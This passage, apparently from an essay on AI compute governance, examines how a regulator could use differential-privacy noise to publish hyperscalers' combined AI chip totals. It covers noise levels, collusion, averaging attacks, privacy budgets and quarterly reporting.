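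The method works for County Business Patterns because it sacrifices the privacy of a small minority of establishments to get accurate totals covering millions of others. Among five hyperscalers, there is no large majority whose privacy would stay protected. At noise of 0.71 million, even Oracle has a privacy loss of 2.1 for its whole fleet. The companies could still accept the arrangement if they only wanted to hide differences of up to 0.5 million, which all five could do at ε = 1. That is 10 percent of Google's fleet and almost half of Oracle's.

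The companies would also have to decide who generates the noise. If the regulator generated it, the regulator could subtract it and recover the exact total. If each company contributed an equal share, Microsoft could subtract its own, reducing the remaining noise from 0.71 to 0.63 million. Three companies working together could reduce it to 0.45 million. The regulator could allow for this by asking every company to add more noise than would otherwise be necessary, but this would make the total less accurate.

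### Repeated answers and renewed budgets

If each answer gets fresh noise, someone can average out most of the noise by asking the same question many times. The average of 50 answers with independent noise of 0.71 million has an error of only 0.1 million. The simplest defence is to save the first answer and repeat it, which uses none of the remaining budget because it reveals nothing new.

Saving answers doesn't help if people can get the same information by asking a different question. For example, anyone can calculate the four-company total by adding the four possible three-company totals and dividing by three. If each of those totals has independent noise of 0.71 million, the result has an error of 0.47 million, which is less than if the regulator had published the four-company total with the same noise. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) shows how to exploit "sticky" noise in Diffix,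 a system for answering questions about private data. A regulator that saves its answers therefore still needs either a budget for different questions or a short list of totals fixed in advance.

It also mustn't reuse the same random number for the next quarter's total, because subtracting one total from the other would cancel the noise and reveal the companies' exact combined growth.

A budget eventually runs out, perhaps when the regulator most needs another answer. If the regulator renews a budget of ε = 1 every year, the losses could add up to 10 after a decade, leaving almost no guarantee of protection. The regulator could instead let protection lapse for old data by promising only that the answers from any 12 months have a combined loss of at most 1. This is easier to justify when fleets grow quickly. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a company's fleet at the end of 2025 would be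 9 percent of its fleet two years later.

But old figures can still help rivals. CoreWeave's old chip counts helped Epoch AI estimate CoreWeave's later fleet, and Google's rivals could similarly use an old figure to check which of their estimation methods had worked best.

The regulator could make a budget last longer by publishing the number of chips the companies added each quarter instead of the running total. Each purchase would then count in only one figure, so every quarter could have its own budget of ε = 1, with noise of 0.71 million. Over four quarters, the error in the companies' combined growth would be 1.4 million, because independent errors partly cancel. If four running totals shared a single budget of ε = 1, each would be off by 2.8 million. The quarterly figures would hide whether Google had bought 0.5 million more chips in one quarter. But if it had bought 0.5 million more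 in every quarter, the privacy losses would add up.
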